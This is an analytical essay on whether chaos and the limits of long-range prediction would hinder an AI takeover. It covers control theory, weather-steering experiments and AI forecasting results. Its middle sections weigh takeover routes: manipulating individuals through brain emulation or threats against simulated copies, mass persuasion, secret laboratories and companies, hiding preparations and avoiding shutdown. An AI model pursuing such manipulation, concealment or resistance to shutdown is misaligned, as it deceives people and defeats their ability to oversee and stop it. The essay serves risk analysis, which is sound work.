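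*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* reasonably argues that to show chaos protects humanity, one would have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering the chaos. It also objects that the argument from chaos would imply that human intelligence is impossible too. That objection works only against someone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence impossible, which Heninger and Johnson do not claim.

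### When long-range forecasts are worth having

Long-range forecasts matter most when people can't easily change their decisions later. In a 2021 paper that Gwern cites, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen model a decision-maker who adapts to a changing environment and pays a cost for each adjustment. Short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones, because the decision-maker can adjust again when new forecasts arrive.

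Millner and Heyen found that short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even if adjustments are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. This supports Gwern's view for decisions that people can revise, but less so for decisions they can make only once, such as how high to build a sea wall.

### Heninger and Johnson's conditions for control

Heninger and Johnson anticipated much of this criticism. On the AI Impacts page about safety arguments, they accept that engineers can sometimes remove chaos from a system, make the chaos irrelevant, or choose which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. They add that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board.

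They also expect any intelligent planner to prefer a less chaotic world, because it is easier to plan in. City planners, for example, try to design roads so that traffic flows smoothly. Fluids are harder to manage because nobody can constrain every part of a fluid the way a track constrains a train.

AI Impacts and its critics still disagree about which systems people or machines can control. AI Impacts says that the controller of a chaotic system must act faster than the Lyapunov time, using a signal of the same sort as one of the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. If chaos at every scale of the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms, a controller would have to make precise microscopic inputs inside the brain more than once a second. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely control a human brain.

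Both conditions are stricter than necessary. In the population equation, the Lyapunov time near the fixed point is about 1.6 steps, but a controller that corrects only every ten steps can still succeed. The interval between corrections can't exceed the prediction horizon, which was 18 steps in the example.

The correction also doesn't have to resemble the disturbance. In the example, the errors are in x and the controller changes r. Someone balancing a broom on one hand waits until the broom starts to lean and then moves the hand, rather than trying to cancel the impact of each air molecule. Similarly, a controller could ignore atomic noise in a brain until it had grown enough to affect neurons or behaviour, and then try to correct it at that scale.

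It is still plausible that a brain can't be completely controlled, because it contains so many neurons. In the guinea pig neurons that AI Impacts describes, uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. A controller would therefore need at least 100 to 200 bits of new information a second for one small network, plus some way to act on that information in time. Controlling a whole brain this way is far beyond any existing technology. But influencing a decision doesn't require control of every neuron. A salesperson, for example, can influence a customer by watching their reactions, answering objections and trying again the next day.

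### Losing contact and facing opponents

Feedback control works only while the controller keeps measuring and correcting the system. If the controller in the population example stops when the error is 2 × 10⁻⁶, the error grows to 0.1 in about 17 steps.

A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's article applied this to manipulation. If people's minds are so chaotic that a manipulator has to keep intervening, then a nature retreat would be enough to free someone from the influence. The commenter called that premise "a big if", and the doubt is justified because habits can last for years without anyone reinforcing them.

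Another commenter argued that chaotic systems are "steerable" because small changes grow, so someone who knows a system's state and dynamics well enough can steer it with an arbitrarily weak influence. This is true only if nothing else disturbs the system. In the population equation, the changes to r can be tiny because the errors are tiny. If random disturbances made the errors a thousand times larger, the corrections would have to be about a thousand times larger too.

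Opponents make steering harder still. A reply to that comment pointed out that an opponent who observes and corrects the system more often can cancel a clever intervention, even if they are much less intelligent, unless the intervention disables them first. Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable by basing their decisions on random numbers that nobody else can influence. To have a lasting effect, the intervention would have to create something that repairs itself and keeps working towards the goal.

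### Could anyone control the weather?

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped start computer weather forecasting, hoped people would learn to control what they could not predict. AI Impacts agrees that weather is partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, if the controller adjusts its inputs daily as uncertainties grow.

Simulations of much simpler systems suggest that small pushes can be enough. In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi of RIKEN and Qiwen Sun experimented with three equations that Lorenz had published in 1963. The state of this system circles within one of two regions, shaped like the wings of a butterfly, and switches between them at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun treated one run of the equations as the real world and made forecasts from imperfect observations of it. They kept the system in their chosen wing by adding small pushes.

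Longer-range forecasts made the control more effective, with pushes smaller than 3% of the error in the observations. Prediction was still valuable because it reduced the force required. In a 2023 follow-up, Sun, Miyoshi and a colleague used small pushes to make extreme events less common in a model with 40 variables arranged around a circle of latitude.

In both experiments, the researchers could change the system's variables directly, which nobody can do to the real atmosphere. Cloud seeding works only on clouds already close to producing rain or snow, and a hurricane releases far more energy than any machine could supply.

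Timing is less of a problem, because errors in a low-pressure system take about three days to double and daily corrections would be frequent enough. A small push made early could replace a large one made later, but the controller would need a forecast accurate enough to show where the push would send the storm. If Lorenz was right about the two-week limit, no controller could choose a push today to produce a particular storm next month.

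Gwern suggests that people who cannot control a hurricane can still control the damage it does. A government could change its tax and insurance policies decades in advance to stop subsidising expensive holiday homes on the coast. This requires a statistical prediction that hurricanes will keep coming, but no forecast of when or where the next one will arrive.

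## Which routes to an AI takeover need long-range prediction

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain control of humanity's future against people's wishes. Writers on AI risk have proposed many ways this could happen. Chaos would obstruct some much more than others, depending on how far ahead the AI has to predict and whether it can adjust its plan as it goes.

### One sentence that leads to nanofactories

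AI Impacts begins with a story about an AI in a "box", meaning it can affect the world only by talking to someone. The AI says something that makes this person use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. That starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with nanofactories (hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule) and everyone's death.

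AI Impacts rightly calls this plan ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on a chaotic system. The plan is an extreme case of open-loop control, since the AI acts once and everything afterwards has to go as predicted. If there are 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of going as planned, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the AI could watch each step and retry it once if it failed, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole plan about 82% of the time, assuming the failures were independent and alerted nobody.

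Few people's worries depend on this story. AI Impacts accepts that it is not a crux for many people, and attributes it to "oral tradition", having never found it in writing. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) mention more typical plans. An AI might set up companies to earn money, win political campaigns in several countries and secretly build laboratories. These projects could take years, but the AI could monitor each one and adjust its approach.

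### Simulating one person

An AI might instead try to control a particular person by emulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the emulation, and sending the person whichever worked best. AI Impacts argues that this is impossible if whole brain emulation is impossible. It notes that, as of 2023, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. It adds that a detailed emulation might do no better than rules of thumb, as in long-range weather forecasting.

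Chaos in the brain would make this plan less reliable, because the AI couldn't be sure that the person would do what the emulation did. But it could run the emulation many times with slightly different starting states. If one message succeeded in 70% of the runs and another in 40%, the AI would choose the first, even without knowing how the person would respond. This requires the emulation to get the probabilities right, which would be hard if they changed unpredictably.

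AI Impacts also doubts a stranger form of manipulation, in which an AI says it has simulated many copies of someone and will torture them unless that person obeys. The threat works only if the person can't tell whether they are a copy. Chaos is a weaker objection here, because a copy whose behaviour slowly drifted from the original's would still not know it was a copy.

### Persuading many people

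A plan that needs many supporters, but no particular ones, requires only statistical prediction. If a message persuades one reader in ten, and a million people read it and decide independently, it should win over about 100,000, give or take a few hundred. In practice people influence each other, so the total is less certain, but the AI still doesn't need to know who will agree.

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg of the UK's AI Security Institute and colleagues published three experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 participants in Britain. Between them, the participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage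 point on average. More than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later.

These models changed people's minds without simulating anyone, and information about the person they were talking to made them only slightly more persuasive. Chaos in an individual brain is therefore not much of an obstacle to this kind of persuasion. But changing someone's answer on a questionnaire is much easier than getting them to help an AI take power. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, but the British experiments didn't test this.

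Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about superhuman manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that being much more intelligent doesn't help much. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's article replied that people are easy to manipulate, and that plenty of people already do it. Both points could be true. Even an AI no more persuasive than a skilled person could talk to millions of people at once.

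### Routes that allow for correction

Several well-known scenarios rely on advantages other than foresight, such as the number of AIs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies could try many things at once and abandon whatever failed.

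The takeover in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, relies on rapid AI research. An AI company automates its own research, and each generation of AI helps build the next. People come to depend on systems that do not share their goals. This research needs little long-range prediction, because a researcher can run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one.

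*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI planning it. Businesses and governments hand over more and more work to AI because it is cheaper or better. Once they no longer depend on human workers and citizens, they have less reason to look after people. These institutions make each decision based on current incentives, so nobody has to foresee the outcome. Unpredictability may even make things worse, because people can't easily tell which decisions will be hard to reverse.

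Chaos is a weak argument against these scenarios because, as with feedback control in general, the AI's forecasts have to stay accurate only until its next chance to correct itself. That doesn't make the scenarios likely, since they also depend on assumptions about what AI systems will want and what people will let them do.

Some steps in a takeover don't allow a second attempt. If an AI openly tried to seize power and failed, people would probably shut it down. Secret preparations are also hard to correct if the first mistake reveals them. Good forecasts would matter much more at these steps than during years of ordinary business or research.

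### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass humans in many technical fields, but argue that its advantage will shrink as the time horizon grows. A sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple one over a short period, but over a long enough period neither can beat a rule of thumb. They call the real world "chaotic" in this loose sense, mainly because it contains so many people who affect each other and are hard to predict.

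They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. They expect the second to have little or no advantage. By the same reasoning, an AI with long-term goals would have to compete against people with powerful AI tools of their own, not people as they are now.

Their evidence is Swedish men's cognitive scores from tests that the army gave to recruits. The average score for the whole population is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

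| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The leaders scored lower than the professionals, although most of the leaders earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scores.

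This is weak evidence about AI. The CEOs' scores rise with company size, and running a large company presumably involves more long-term planning than running a small one. The data also come only from humans, whose abilities vary little compared with the gap people imagine between humans and a superintelligence.

AI Impacts agrees with part of the argument. It says that each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit in a chaotic system, but the skill needed to do as well as possible doesn't necessarily fall, because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult. If leaders also need charisma, and few people have both charisma and exceptional intelligence, that would explain the Swedish scores equally well.

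AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap between humans with these tools and a superintelligence may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

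### AI forecasts of world events

Forecasting tournaments are a more direct test. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy.

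In 2025, AI systems were clearly behind the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would catch up in late 2026.

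AI models caught up slightly early. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' scores. One of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events.

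Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Teams usually do better. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, which superforecasters have consistently beaten.

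The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. It scores each side by the probabilities it gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team lost by 20 points per question, meaning it typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap has since fallen to 0.26 points, or about 0.3% less probability, which is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

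AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to humans and AI systems. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with an AI forecasting company, had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best humans, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

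Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but barely. AI now matches trained teams but has not clearly passed them. If it stays at that level for several years, that will support their view that humans were already near the best possible performance. The change since spring 2026 is too small to show whether progress has stopped.

These results mostly concern questions that resolve within weeks or months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the same accuracy would extend to longer horizons and vaguer questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It tested 28 models on a simulated world with cities, territories and treasuries. More capable models tended to make better forecasts at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones at the longest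 (−0.42).

That reversal probably came from a correctable fault in the models, such as overestimating the chance that a trend would continue. Chaos alone can't explain it. Past the prediction horizon, a more capable forecaster should do no better than a weaker one, but it shouldn't do worse either, since it could always give the same cautious answer.

A planner also needs to forecast what will happen *if* it takes a certain action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts he spoke to at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse at these questions than the top superforecasters. AI may therefore be worse at planning than its success in forecasting tournaments suggests.

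### Outperforming people without perfect foresight

An AI trying to take over would have to outperform people, who face the same physical limits. Kaj Sotala made this point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), in reply to Anderson and Lawrence. Lawrence had argued, much as Heninger and Johnson did later, that growing uncertainty in forecasts places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them.

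The differences between human forecasters support Sotala's argument. In tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala also cites research suggesting that people can keep track of only about three causes and six stages when they imagine how a situation will develop. A computer model can include thousands of variables.

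Adding more variables to a forecast won't always improve it. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how anyone could have predicted the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They conclude that long-term political forecasting fails because history is too complex, not because the experts are incompetent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also says that there is a limit to how well anyone can predict social systems, but that nobody knows where it is.

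A skilled player can still win in an uncertain environment. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because good decisions reliably improve the odds in both without guaranteeing success. Sotala compares a superintelligence to an expert game player, who can't work out a winning strategy before the first move but responds to each new position better than a novice. He thinks it couldn't make a single "superplan" for conquering the world, but it might learn and adapt faster than its opponents.

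Sotala concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible, but the support for this is thin, resting mainly on the lack of proof that AI would need longer. The reply to Lawrence is stronger, since people have built empires and global companies that nobody could have fully planned from the start.

Heninger and Johnson's argument gives good reason to doubt stories in which an AI foresees every human response years in advance. Any planner, however intelligent, would face surprises and have to leave room for mistakes. An AI considering a takeover couldn't be certain of success, and if failure meant being shut down, that uncertainty might deter it or lead it to wait. It might also make mistakes that people noticed in time to respond. How much protection this gives depends on whether people are watching and can still stop the AI when it makes a mistake.
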